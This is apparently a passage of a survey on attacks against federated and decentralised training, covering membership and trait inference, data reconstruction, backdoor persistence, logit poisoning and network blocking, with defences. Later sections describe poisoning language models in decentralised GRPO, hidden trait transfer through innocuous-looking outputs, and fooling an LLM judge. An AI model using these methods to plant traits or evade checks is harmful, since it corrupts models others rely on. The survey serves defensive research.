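Attackers can also alter the shared model in one round and observe how other clients' training changes it in the next. In a gradient ascent attack, a malicious client pushes the model to do badly on a record. If another client has that record, its next round of training pulls the model back, which the attacker can observe. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) tested several such attacks on Texas100, a set of hospital records. Under FedAvg, passive observation was right 64% of the time, gradient ascent 83%, and the paper's own poisoning attack 90%. When the server replaced the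 average with the median, a rule meant to limit poisoning, passive observation fell to 58%, but the new attack still reached 91%. These tests compare attacks over the same training process, so they don't show how many rounds each one needs.

### Traits and images

*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) directly compares an attacker who sees one round with one who sees several. The attacker tries to infer private facts other than membership, such as whether a batch of records comes from men or women, what share of the batch has some trait, or which of five people it belongs to.

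Their attacker has some similar data of his own. For each round, he computes gradients on this data and trains a predictor to guess the trait from a gradient. He then combines the predictions from all the rounds he saw. If each of ten independent rounds gives odds of 60 to 40 for "women", the combined odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, the attacker did better on most datasets with gradients from several rounds than with those from the best single round. With several rounds, the attacker could tell batches of men's census records from batches of women's with an AUC of 0.99, although sex was not among the features used for training. But the setup made this easy, because all 16 records in a batch were from people of the same sex and the client computed its gradient on the same batch every round.

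Seeing ten rounds was no better than seeing five when the attacker had only 100 records of his own. Near the end of training, gradients are small and differ little, so a predictor needs more data to infer the shared trait from them. With too little data, each predictor makes errors, and these add up when the attacker combines the rounds. Seeing several rounds helped most with batches of four. In larger batches, the trait was so clear that one round was often nearly enough.

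Li and colleagues' single-round attacks became weaker as training went on, while Zari and colleagues' membership inference attacks became stronger. A server that stops training early therefore protects clients from membership inference, but the rounds it cuts reveal the least about such traits.

The same seems to be true of reconstructing images. In *AGIC*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022) reconstructed small images from gradients that a client computed on its first and second pass through the data. The typical pixel error was about 9.6% of the brightness range using the first pass, 11.1% using the second, and 8.5% using both. Adding the second pass helped, but the server could already recover most of the image from the first.

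To combine two passes, the server also has to work out which updates contain the same image. Xu and colleagues make a rough reconstruction from each update and pair the reconstructions that look most alike. This matched 98% of images correctly when each update came from one image, but only about 70% when each came from four. Larger batches would presumably make matching even harder.

### A server that narrows its search

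A malicious server has more to gain from extra rounds because it can use each reply to decide what model to send next. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the server searches a client's data much as someone might find a word in a dictionary by repeatedly halving the pages left to search.

The attack works on models with a fully connected first layer. The server gives all the neurons in this layer the same weights but different biases. The weights turn each record into a single score, and each neuron's bias sets the score above which it responds. If one neuron responds to scores above 40 and the next to scores above 50, the difference between their gradients, after a correction for scale, comes only from records that score between 40 and 50. If only one record falls in that range, the server can calculate it exactly by the same division that recovers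 a sample from a single update.

Suppose a client has three records with scores of 12, 14 and 70, on a scale from 0 to 100.

- In the first round, the server splits the scale at 50 and finds something in both halves.
- In the second, it splits the halves at 25 and 75. It finds something between 0 and 25 and between 50 and 75, and drops the two empty ranges.
- In the third, it splits the remaining ranges at 12.5 and 62.5. The records at 12 and 14 are now in different ranges, so each of the three records is alone.

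With 1,000 neurons, the server can test 1,000 thresholds in each round instead of one or two.

Diana and colleagues reported in 2025 that a version of this search recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet photographs from one batch in 10 rounds. The search could detect an empty range but couldn't distinguish a range holding one record from a range holding several, so it kept splitting every occupied range until the pieces reached a fixed width. If two records were closer together than that width, the server got a mixture of them and couldn't detect that they were mixed.

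With photographs, a person can often see that something is wrong. A mixture of two census records just looks like another census record.

In the 2026 version, the server can check whether a range holds a single record. Between rounds, it changes the weights of the last layer, which changes how strongly each record contributes to the gradient. If a range holds one record, its contribution changes in size but not direction. If it holds two, their proportions almost always change, and so does the direction of their sum. The server can then stop searching ranges that hold a single record and use its thresholds on the others.

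Diana and colleagues tried both versions on a client with 2,048 census records. The new version recovered all of them in 11 rounds and could confirm this in the twelfth. The older version needed 20 rounds, even though the researchers gave it the smallest distance between any two scores.

However, the older version was faster at first. After four rounds it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records, mixed with about 430 false ones. After eight rounds it had 1,750 correct and 120 false. A client that left after four rounds would already have had almost half its records exposed, though the server could not have distinguished them from the false ones.

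The number of rounds matters for this attack. One round with 1,000 thresholds creates at most 999 ranges, too few to separate 2,048 records. But the client has to use the same data in every round. In the main tests, the client computed one gradient over all its records each round. A hospital might do that, but a phone that joins once gives the server only the first step of the search. A client that draws a new random batch each round would also disrupt the search, because the records in each range would keep changing.

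The attack also assumes that clients don't inspect the model, but a first layer in which every neuron has the same weights should be easy to spot. Secure aggregation might help less than expected. If the same clients take part every time and use all their data, the sum of their gradients behaves like the gradient of one larger dataset. In principle the server could search that dataset instead, and the only thing it wouldn't learn is which client each record came from.

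### Backdoors after the attacker leaves

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only on inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. In experiments on backdoors, the number of rounds can mean either how many rounds the attacker joins or how many rounds of honest training follow.

One round can be enough to insert a backdoor. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), the attacker trains a model with the backdoor and then enlarges his update so that averaging does not cancel it out. In one test, the trigger was a striped wall behind a car in a picture. After five normal rounds, a single attacker took part in one round, and the backdoor immediately worked almost 100% of the time. Adding poisoned examples to the training data without enlarging the update had no effect in one round.

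The backdoor faded over the next 95 honest rounds, at a rate that depended on the trigger. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, perhaps because honest clients also had pictures of green cars and trained the model to classify them correctly. In a test on text, even a fairly poor backdoor kept working for more than 20 rounds.

*Neurotoxin* (2022) uses the example of a single parameter to explain why backdoors fade. The attacker sets the parameter to the value the backdoor needs, then stops participating. If honest clients also use that parameter, any later update may change it back. If the chance of this were 2% per round, the backdoor would have a 13% chance of surviving 100 rounds. The backdoor therefore becomes less likely to survive as honest training continues.

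Attackers have responded by altering parameters that honest clients rarely change. *SDBA* (2024) leaves out the parameters with the largest gradients for this reason, and argues that a lasting backdoor also requires the attacker to take part in several rounds. Durability tests often allow this. They measure a backdoor's lifespan, which *Chameleon* (2023) defines as how long its success rate stays above a chosen threshold after the last poisoned round.

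Some recent backdoors last much longer than earlier ones. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested a new backdoor in training on small images, with a defence called FLAME in use. Malicious clients took part in the first 400 rounds and then left. The new backdoor's success rate stayed high afterwards, while the success rates of Neurotoxin and an older method gradually declined.

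How long a backdoor appears to last can depend on the success rate chosen as the threshold. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies surveillance systems, found that success rates above 40% fell quickly once the attack stopped, but lower rates persisted for hundreds of rounds. One backdoor never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack. It would seem short-lived with a threshold of 50%, but almost permanent with a threshold of 20%. Part of that 20% might be ordinary error, so it would also help to know how often a clean model makes the same mistake. The most persistent attack was sparse, and the peak success rate generally predicted poorly how long a backdoor would last.

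An attacker who can choose when to take part should wait until near the end, when few honest rounds remain to weaken the backdoor. If the server picks clients at random, a longer run gives the attacker more chances to be picked but also allows more honest training afterwards, and these tests don't show which effect is larger.

Most such experiments also give the attacker more clients than they could easily get. If an app has ten million users, making 10% of clients malicious would mean compromising a million phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) tested poisoning under conditions closer to those of real systems and found that simple defences that require little computation made federated learning highly robust. It concentrated on attacks that try to reduce a model's accuracy in general, so its result doesn't settle whether these defences also work against backdoors.

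A backdoor needs far fewer attackers. If 0.1% of phones are malicious and the server picks 1,000 phones per round, at least one attacker takes part in 63% of rounds. If the server picks 50, that falls to about 5%, which is still some 50 rounds out of 1,000. But to replace the model alone, one attacker among 1,000 participants has to enlarge their update about a thousandfold, and a server can prevent this by limiting the size of updates. With such a limit, the attacker would have to rely on many small contributions, so the number of rounds matters more.

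### Training with fewer rounds

Designers can greatly reduce the number of rounds. In one-shot federated learning, each client finishes training its own model and then sends a single message. DiLoCo, a method for training language models on machines with slow connections, lets nodes take hundreds of training steps between exchanges.

An attacker who sees only one message has no sequence to follow. This should greatly reduce the attack's success in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, where a single measurement of gradient similarity identified under 10% of members. It would also stop the search used by Diana and colleagues after its first step.

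Other attacks need only one round. In *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (2022), the server sends the client a manipulated model and learns with perfect accuracy whether the client has a certain record. It needs no data except the record itself. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's malicious server also needed only one round. Reducing the number of rounds is therefore a weak defence when clients can't trust the server.

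With an honest-but-curious server, the privacy risk depends largely on what the single message contains. A client that trains to the end on its own data may memorise it thoroughly, and Zari and colleagues' results suggest that models from late in training reveal the most about which records were in the training data. Part of the risk might therefore move from the sequence of messages to the last one. CoFedMID avoids this problem by making clients use each record less often.

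Reconstruction probably becomes harder when each message covers more work. Xu and colleagues attacked updates based on eight images, which the client processed in one step or divided among several. The reconstructions got worse as the number of steps increased, even though the images were the same. But Xia and colleagues' attack showed that many local steps alone don't guarantee privacy. DiLoCo's local steps should help mainly because they usually cover far more data.

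Using fewer rounds seems to both hinder and help poisoning attacks. The attacker has fewer chances to send malicious messages, but each message changes the model more, and less honest training follows to remove a backdoor. In one-shot learning, no training follows unless the server trains the combined model further. With fewer rounds, the server also loses the history it needs for defences such as worker momentum.

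These conclusions about one-shot learning and DiLoCo come from experiments on other kinds of training. None of the experiments described here tests them directly, which would require training the same model to the same accuracy with many messages and with few, then running the same attacks on both. On the present evidence, fewer rounds should reduce the risk from attackers who compare messages over time, but should do little to hinder attackers who need only one message, and who may learn more from it.

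## Experiments on exchanged outputs, activations and samples

Most of the attacks so far exploit gradients or parameters, so designers might have nodes exchange something else. Supeksala and colleagues' claim that exchange enlarges the attack surface covers such alternatives, since they list batches of samples and model outputs as the main things nodes share in each round. The experimental results are mixed. Exchanging predictions makes it much harder to reconstruct training data and limits how much damage a Byzantine node can do, but it still reveals who is in the data. Activations can expose a record more directly than gradients do, and exchanged samples give an attacker a new way to change the outputs of other nodes' models.

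### How federated distillation works

A typical scheme for exchanging predictions is FedMD, which Li and Wang proposed in 2019. Each round has four steps:

1. Each client trains its model on its own data.
2. It runs the model on a public set of images and sends the server the logits, which are raw scores for each possible label.
3. The server averages the clients' logits for each image and sends the averages back.
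4. The clients train their models to reproduce these averages.

With 5,000 public images and ten labels, a client sends 50,000 numbers per round, while the image classifier ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. The server never receives the client's model or a gradient, so it can't use gradient matching or analytic recovery. It can only study the model's outputs on the public images.

### Recovering faces from predictions

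A client's predictions on public data can be enough to work out roughly what a person in its private data looks like. The attack in *Breaching FedMD* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) relies on the client's model recognising people in its training photographs more confidently than the model of a server that has never seen them. The server trains its own model on the public data, so it has two predictions for each public face, its own and the client's. It trains another network to reconstruct the face from both predictions. To reconstruct a target's face, the server gives this network a made-up pair of predictions that a private photograph of the target would probably produce, in which the client's model identifies the person with very high confidence and the server's with less.

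The table shows how often the attack worked with ten clients. DS-FL is a variant of FedMD that uses unlabelled public images, and FedGEMS is a variant in which the server trains its own larger model. The only photographs of the targeted people in the public data were blurred, taken in their youth, or edited to add a mask.

| Scheme | Public photos blurred | Public photos from youth | Public photos masked |
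|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD | 74.5% | 63.5% | 79.0% |
| DS-FL | 62.5% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| FedGEMS | 20.0% | 26.5% | 71.5% |

Takahashi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the result resembled the average of the person's private photographs more than the average of anybody else's photographs, private or public. The server therefore recovers a typical face for each person rather than a particular photograph. This is still a serious leak in face recognition, but an average scan of a hospital's pneumonia patients would reveal little about any one of them.

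The attack usually used an image generator to remove masks or sharpen blurred faces. The generator probably didn't invent most of the reconstructed faces, because the attack on FedMD still succeeded 65.5 to 76.5% of the time without it. The reconstructions shown in the paper also became clearer as training went on. The server only reads what clients send, so it is honest but curious in the usual sense, although Takahashi and colleagues call it malicious. They didn't test any defences.

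### Membership and label shares

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, tried to infer the share of each label in a client's data and whether a given record was in that data.

The server can easily estimate a client's label shares by averaging the client's predicted probabilities over a set of public images with equal numbers of each label. This works because a model trained on many cat images gives "cat" a higher probability, even for an image of a horse. In tests of DS-FL on CIFAR-10 with very uneven label shares across clients, the largest error for any label averaged 16 percentage points, compared with 57 for random guesses. In a hospital's data, the label shares might be the shares of patients with each diagnosis.

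To test whether a record is in a client's private training data, the server adds the record to the public set and measures how confidently the client labels it. If clients have similar data, the server can compare this confidence with that of the other clients. Otherwise, it compares it with that of 32 imitations of the client's model, which it trains using the client's predictions on the rest of the public set. The imitations behave much like the original but were not trained on the private records.

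Suppose the client gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 and the imitations give it about 0.70. The attack converts each probability *p* to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which gives 3.89 and 0.85. If the imitations' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the client's score is about 2.5 standard deviations above their average, so the client probably trained on the record.

When the server could mislabel at most 1% of non-members as members, this attack identified up to 35.8% of members on CIFAR-10, 5.9% on a set of shopping records and 3.3% on small pictures of clothing. Random guessing would identify 1%. When the limit was 0.1%, the attack identified up to 19.4% on CIFAR-10. That is more than a single measurement of gradient similarity found in the experiments on FedMIA, so sharing predictions doesn't necessarily hide membership better than sharing gradients. The comparison is loose, because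 the datasets and models differed, and each of these clients had trained for 20 passes over only about 4,000 images before sending anything.

Shi and colleagues call this server honest but curious too, although it plants records among the public images and so does more than read what it receives. A client could refuse to label any public image that is also in its own data. The server then has to estimate the missing prediction from an imitation or from noisy versions of the record. It identified about 4% of members this way.

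The leak did not grow with the number of rounds. The attack that used imitations weakened over the first rounds and then levelled off, while the one that used other clients stayed about as strong throughout. Clients memorise their own data whenever they train on it, but training on the averaged predictions counteracts this. The leak depended more on how long clients trained between messages. The attack identified 8.1% of members when clients made two passes over their data per round, and 15.4% when they made six. But Shi and colleagues measured membership attacks on one round at a time, so a server might still learn more by combining rounds, as FedMIA does with updates.

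They also tested differentially private training.

| Noise level | ε | Model accuracy | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 59.1% | 15.8% |
| 0.1 | Over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | Over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.3% | 1.3% |

Even the smallest amount of noise stopped most of the attack, but it lowered accuracy by ten points, and the corresponding ε was so large that it gave practically no privacy guarantee. The highest noise level still gave no meaningful guarantee and left the model barely useful.

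### Copying a client's model

A server that collects enough of a client's predictions can train a copy of the client's model and then attack the copy. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, trained such copies on the logits a client had sent. On handwritten characters, the copy was 83.8% accurate and the client's model 83.4%. When the private data were photographs of house numbers and the public images showed animals and vehicles, the copy was 53.8% accurate and the client's model 53.6%.

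However, equal accuracy doesn't show that the server has copied this particular client. The clients in the main tests had similar data, so a copy of any of them should be about equally accurate. The server could also train a decent model from the averaged predictions, which the scheme gives it anyway. To show that private information leaked, Wan and colleagues would have to check whether the copy makes the same mistakes as the original, or run a membership attack on it.

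In their study, a single round of the client's logits gave the server most of what it could copy. Averaging the logits over four recent rounds before training the copy raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 71.3% in one setting and from 69.7% to 72.1% in another. Adding a fifth round didn't help, perhaps because older predictions came from a less well-trained model.

Wan and colleagues propose a defence, FedLP, in which the client adds noise to the score of only one label, chosen to most disrupt the training of a copy of its model. At equal protection, this reduced accuracy on handwritten characters by about eight points less than ordinary noise did. But in the two harder settings, limiting the copy to 61% accuracy lowered the client's own model from 71% to about 59%, so the copy was still at least as good as the original. The client also adds the same random number to that label's score for every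 public image in a round. A server could probably estimate this shift by comparing the client's average scores with those from earlier rounds, and then subtract it.

All these attacks require the server to see each client's predictions separately. Basic FedMD needs only the average of these predictions, so secure aggregation could in principle hide the individual ones. However, the server would then lose the information it needs to recognise a Byzantine client.

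### Poisoned predictions

A single Byzantine node can set an ordinary average of parameters to anything it likes, because parameters have no upper limit. Probabilities do. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, analyse a scheme in which clients send probabilities for each public image and the server trains its model on the averages. Two lists of probabilities can never be further than √2 apart. If a fraction α of clients is Byzantine, the attack therefore changes the server's gradient by at most

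√2 · *C* · α

where *C* depends on the model and the public data but not on what the attackers send. The attackers also can't set any parameter directly, since they only influence the labels on which the server trains.

With distillation among 20 clients on the image set CINIC-10, nine Byzantine clients that all gave the same random label to each image cut accuracy only from 80.2% to 76.9%. FedAvg collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise as parameters. The comparison is biased toward distillation because the FedAvg server took a plain average, with no robust aggregation rule or limit on the size of updates.

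More sophisticated attacks do far more damage. Suppose the honest clients' average prediction for an image of a ship is 60% ship, 30% lorry and 10% dog, and 45% of clients are Byzantine. If the Byzantine clients all answer "dog" with certainty, the overall average becomes 33% ship, 16.5% lorry and 50.5% dog, and the server learns to label the image as a dog. If the honest clients had been 95% sure of "ship", it would have remained the top label, with 52%. The attackers can therefore change the top label only when honest clients are fairly unsure or attackers are numerous.

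On CINIC-10, an attack that chose the label honest clients thought least likely reduced accuracy to 54.6%, and one that chose the label least similar to the honest answer reduced it to 45.9%. In both attacks, the attackers saw every honest prediction before sending their own. The second attack also took its label similarities from an already trained model, which Roux and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

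Their defence, ExpGuard, weights each client by its record over time. In each round, the server scores every client by how far its predictions lie from the others' and multiplies the client's weight by e^(−score). If honest clients score 0.1 per round and an attacker scores 0.5, their weights after ten rounds are 0.37 and 0.007. More rounds help the defender, as with worker momentum. Against the stronger attack, ExpGuard kept accuracy at 79.2%, compared with 71.2% for the geometric median and 65.9% for an older filter called Cronus.

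Attackers can hide by sending only predictions that some honest client has made. For each image, they all copy the honest prediction that does the most harm. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 66.8% without attackers. With ExpGuard, it was 57.2% and 62.1% under the two original attacks, and 49.3% and 46.4% under their hidden versions. Roux and colleagues found that a plain average withstood the hidden attacks slightly better than ExpGuard. Limiting what a node can send prevents one attacker from taking total control, but it doesn't protect a system in which almost half the nodes are malicious. The clients in these tests also had similar data. With different data, honest clients would disagree more, and attackers could hide among a wider range of predictions.

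Three other papers from 2024 introduced attacks of this kind. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* describes an attack that alters logits so that other clients' models become confident in wrong answers. The attack in *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* does more damage by also controlling how confident the false predictions look. In *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, Yu, Zhu and Hu shuffle the logits among the labels and propose a way to detect this.

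*Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2026) reviewed about 50 studies of distillation in federated learning and found that only 6% dealt with poisoning, backdoors or Byzantine clients. Many of the studies claimed that distillation itself reduces such attacks, but they rarely measured how often attacks succeeded with and without it.

### Activations in split learning

In split learning, the client sends the server the activations of its first layers. Vargas Guerrero and colleagues warn that activations are easy to exploit because they preserve the geometry of the input. Patients with similar records usually have similar activations, while the activations of very different patients are usually far apart. The first layers have to keep much of this structure because the server needs it to make predictions.

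A server that has a copy of the client's layers can often calculate the input. Suppose the client's layer turns a record of two numbers into their sum and difference, and the client sends 8 and −2. The only record that fits is (3, 5). Real layers also apply functions such as ReLU that discard some information, but early layers often produce more numbers than they receive, so enough information may remain to recover the input.

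An activation is in one respect more exposed than a gradient, because it comes from a single record. A gradient usually averages over a batch, so an attacker has to separate the records. Secure aggregation can't protect activations, because the server has to process each one individually.

The best-known attack on split learning, feature-space hijacking, works even if the server doesn't know the client's layers. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi described it in *Unleashing the Tiger* (2021). The malicious server uses public data similar to the client's to train its own first layers, together with a decoder that turns their activations back into inputs. It then sends the client gradients that push the client's layers towards producing the same kind of activations, instead of the gradients for the agreed task. Once the client's activations resemble the server's, the decoder can reconstruct the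 client's private data from them.

This attack takes thousands of exchanges, because the client's layers change only a little each time. More rounds therefore help the attacker, but they also give the client time to detect the attack. In *SplitGuard* (2021), Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek have the client occasionally send batches with random labels. An honest server's gradients look different for these batches, because the false labels contradict what the model has learned. A hijacking server ignores the labels, so its gradients show no such difference, and the client can stop training.

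With language models, a single exchange of activations can be enough to reveal the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that two different texts almost never produce the same activations in the usual kind of text-generating model. They compared billions of pairs of texts on six models and found no matches. Like *DAGER*, their method rebuilds a text from left to right. The attacker tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the exchanged activation, and moves on to the next position. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most five million trials, whereas trying every possible text would be infeasible.

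The attacker has to know the layers that produced the activations. A server knows them if a client fine-tunes a public model and leaves its first layers unchanged. If the client also trains those layers, the activations no longer match exactly, and the server would have to look for the closest token instead.

### Models split across untrusted nodes

The same exposure exists when volunteers each hold a few layers of a large model, as in *Agora*, but tampering is a greater worry there than privacy. A node in the middle can influence layers it doesn't hold by altering the activations it passes forward and the gradients it passes back. Lu, Dai and colleagues demonstrated a poisoning attack by such nodes in *Exploring the Robustness of Pipeline-Parallelism-Based Decentralized Training* (2024) and proposed a training framework that detects it.

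Robust aggregation rules help less here than in federated learning. The median, for example, works because many nodes each send their own estimate of the same gradient. When a batch passes through a chain of nodes, only one node computes each activation, so there is no other version to compare it with. If several nodes hold the same layers, the organisers can have one repeat another's work, but the repeated calculations use computing power that could have gone into training.

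### Written answers as messages

Samples can be as revealing as the data they come from. Vargas Guerrero and colleagues point out that when clients send synthetic records, privacy depends on whether the generator has memorised real ones. In newer systems, nodes exchange text their models generated in response to shared questions. This text needn't contain private data, but other nodes train on it directly, so a malicious node can try to manipulate what their models learn.

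Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied this in a decentralised version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models to reason. For each question, the nodes produce a group of answers and share them. Every node checks each answer automatically, usually giving 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. It then calculates how much better each answer did than its group:

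advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Every word in an answer gets the same credit, which an attacker can exploit. If the attacker submits a correct solution that also contains an unwanted phrase, training reinforces the phrase as much as the mathematics.

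If an attacker supplies three of the 12 answers in a group, all correct, and the nine honest answers are all wrong, each of the attacker's answers has an advantage of 1.73. If six of the nine honest answers are right, every correct answer, including the attacker's, has an advantage of 0.58. The attack therefore works best early in training, while honest models still fail most of the time.

In the main experiments, one of four nodes was malicious. The nodes trained small language models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. Each round had 32 questions, with 12 answers to each. Blagoev and colleagues tried four attacks, repeated each five times, and tested two defences.

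| What the attacker taught | Result without a defence | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | In almost 100% of honest models' answers within about 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| That 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Worked only after about 50 rounds |
| Use of the attacker's code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Answers more than doubled in length | Failed | Failed |

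The code attack may have scored lowest because many programs did not need the functions in the attacker's library. Yet it may be the most dangerous, because the attacker could leave the library harmless during training and change it once people were using the model.

The attacks could work with fewer than a quarter of the nodes malicious. A very small share of attackers achieves little when every node answers the same questions, but if each node chooses its own, an attacker writes the whole group of answers, including those its malicious answers are compared with. The arithmetic attack then lost little strength as the share of attackers fell. Keeping the correct answers from the nodes didn't help, because an attacker could usually work them out with the model. GRPO's standard penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help either. On models with 3 billion parameters, most of the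 attacks took longer but still worked, and the lengthening attack did more harm than before.

### Checking exchanged answers

The token check works only if all nodes have the same model. A node runs each answer it receives through its own model and rejects the answer if any token is not among the model's 50 most probable tokens at that point. An irrelevant phrase at the start of a solution fails this check, but "5" after "2 + 2 =" passes, because almost any digit is among the 50 most probable tokens there.

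The judge is a separate language model, with 14 billion parameters, that reads every answer and sets its reward to zero if it finds something wrong or irrelevant. It can also be used when nodes have different models. In a direct test, it let through 1.5% of answers with false arithmetic and 3.8% of those with the unwanted phrase. It also rejected a quarter of good solutions taken from the training data, compared with only 5% when it gave no written reasoning. Blagoev and colleagues call this a slight increase in errors. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the good solutions but let through 37% of answers with the unwanted phrase. It often did not mention the phrase, perhaps because it focused on the mathematics. When the model in training was used as its own judge, nothing rewarded it for correct verdicts, and it ended up accepting everything.

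Neither defence catches the lengthening attack, in which the attacker asks the shared model the same question many times and submits the longest correct answers. The model wrote each answer and a judge finds each one sound, so the harm comes only from the selection. A limit on length would cap the damage, but a sensible limit depends on the task, and some problems need long answers.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter check but did not build it. If all nodes have the same model and do their arithmetic in exactly the same way, and everyone knows the random seed behind each answer, any node can rerun the calculation and check whether the text matches. That would expose every edited answer. It would also stop the lengthening attack if the system assigned the seeds, but not if attackers could try many seeds and report the one that gave the longest answer.

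None of the attacks was designed to evade a defence that the attacker knew about. An attacker who knew about the judge might, for example, add text that persuades it to accept an answer, so the results probably overstate how well the judge works.

### Traits that a filter can't see

Both defences look for something suspicious in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that text with no visible trace of a trait can still pass it on. They gave a language model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards.

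Harmful traits spread in the same way. A model trained on numbers from a model that had learned to behave badly gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on written reasoning about mathematics problems also passed on the trait, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions that looked harmless.

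The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points. To explain this, Cloud and colleagues prove that if two models start with the same parameters and one has changed slightly, a small enough training step on its outputs moves the other in the same general direction, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. They also trained a small image classifier to imitate another network's outputs on random noise. It learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits, although those outputs did not stand for digits. This suggests that harmless public images don't guarantee harmless messages in federated distillation either, at least if clients start from the same model.

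The finding matters most for systems in which every node trains the same model, since they meet the condition for hidden transfer. An attacker could alter its copy of the model and submit correct, ordinary-looking answers. A judge would have no reason to reject them, and the token check would probably pass them too, because a slightly altered model mostly produces tokens that are also likely under the original. Rerunning the calculation should still expose the change, since the altered model's output would eventually differ from the original's.

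Nobody appears to have tested this hidden transfer in decentralised GRPO. It might be weaker there because honest nodes would also train on each other's answers and learn only from those that did better than average, whereas Cloud and colleagues' models trained only on the altered model's output. Using different models on different nodes would probably block most of the transfer, but nodes could then no longer check answers by rerunning them on their own model.

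## Experiments on network traffic and on removing the server

Nearly every attack so far requires the attacker to read messages or take part in training. Once nodes encrypt and authenticate their messages, an outsider on the network can do neither, but he can still see which machines are communicating and cut some of them off. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) found that an attacker with little more than these abilities can make a model fail on one kind of input while it works almost normally on the rest.

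### Blocking the clients that matter

Suppose phones are training a keyboard model together, and only a few of their owners write in a minority language. A government that controls the network could block those phones' updates, so that the model never learns the language. It might jam their radio signals, take over a router or divert their traffic by announcing false routes. Finding the right phones is hard, since encryption hides what each one sends.

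The attacker in Severi and colleagues' study gets the shared model by joining as an ordinary client, and has some examples of the class he wants to damage. In each round, he does three things:

1. He notes which clients exchange traffic with the server.
2. He measures how far the shared model's loss on his examples has fallen since the previous round.
3. He credits that improvement to every client that took part.

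The attacker then averages each client's credits and blocks the clients with the highest averages. Suppose client A took part in three rounds, in which the loss fell by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Client B took part in the first of these rounds and in two others, in which the loss rose by 0.1 and 0.2. A's average credit is 0.3 and B's is 0, so the attacker blocks A.

This takes many rounds because the attacker can't judge a client he hasn't seen. Severi and colleagues calculate that if the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, he needs roughly 46 rounds to see them all. On average, about 12 clients have not appeared after 20 rounds, and about one is still missing after 46. Seeing a client once isn't enough to judge it, because all clients in a round get the same credit, whether useful or not. But the longer the attacker waits, the better the model learns the class he wants to damage.

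One set of tests used DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia texts in 14 categories. Of the 60 clients, 15 held texts from the target category, and the server picked ten clients per round. With encryption, the attacker had identified ten of the 15 after 30 rounds and about 12 after 70. Random guessing would find about four. Without encryption, the attacker found all 15 within 20 rounds.

The table shows the model's accuracy on one DBPedia category after 300 rounds, with five clients blocked. In the last two columns, the attacker also controls five clients that send poisoned updates.

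| Protection | No attack | Blocking | Blocking, with defence | Blocking and poisoning | Blocking and poisoning, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 17% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Encryption | 87% | 22% | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Encryption and secure aggregation | 87% | 32% | 96% | 0% | 93% |

Severi and colleagues highlight the fall from 87% to 17%, which comes from the unencrypted case, but encryption barely helped here. The attacker has the same knowledge in the second and third rows, and each figure averages only four runs, so the ten-point difference between 22% and 32% is probably due to chance. The smaller difference between 17% and 22% could also be due to chance.

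Encryption helped much more on handwritten digits, where the attacker found it harder to identify the useful clients. Blocking ten clients lowered accuracy on the digit 0 from 80% to 50% without encryption, but only to 76% with it.

Blocking five selected clients cut accuracy on another DBPedia category from 53% to 6% despite encryption, while blocking five random clients had almost no effect. The model's overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average in the encrypted tests, so an operator who checked only that figure might not notice the attack.

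An attacker who sees only part of the network can still reduce the model's accuracy. In a test on pictures of clothing, the attacker could observe the encrypted traffic of 20 of the 60 clients. Accuracy on the target class fell by about 44% of its original value, which would be a drop from 55% to about 31%.

### Picking useful clients more often

The server can defend itself by running the same search as the attacker and doubling the chance of picking the clients it finds. It then receives updates more often from useful clients the attacker missed. On DBPedia, this raised accuracy above the original 87%, because too few clients had originally held the category. When the attacker combined blocking with poisoning, the server also had to limit the size of each update. With encryption, limiting update size alone left accuracy at 0%, and picking useful clients more often alone left it at 5%, but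 using both restored it to 95%.

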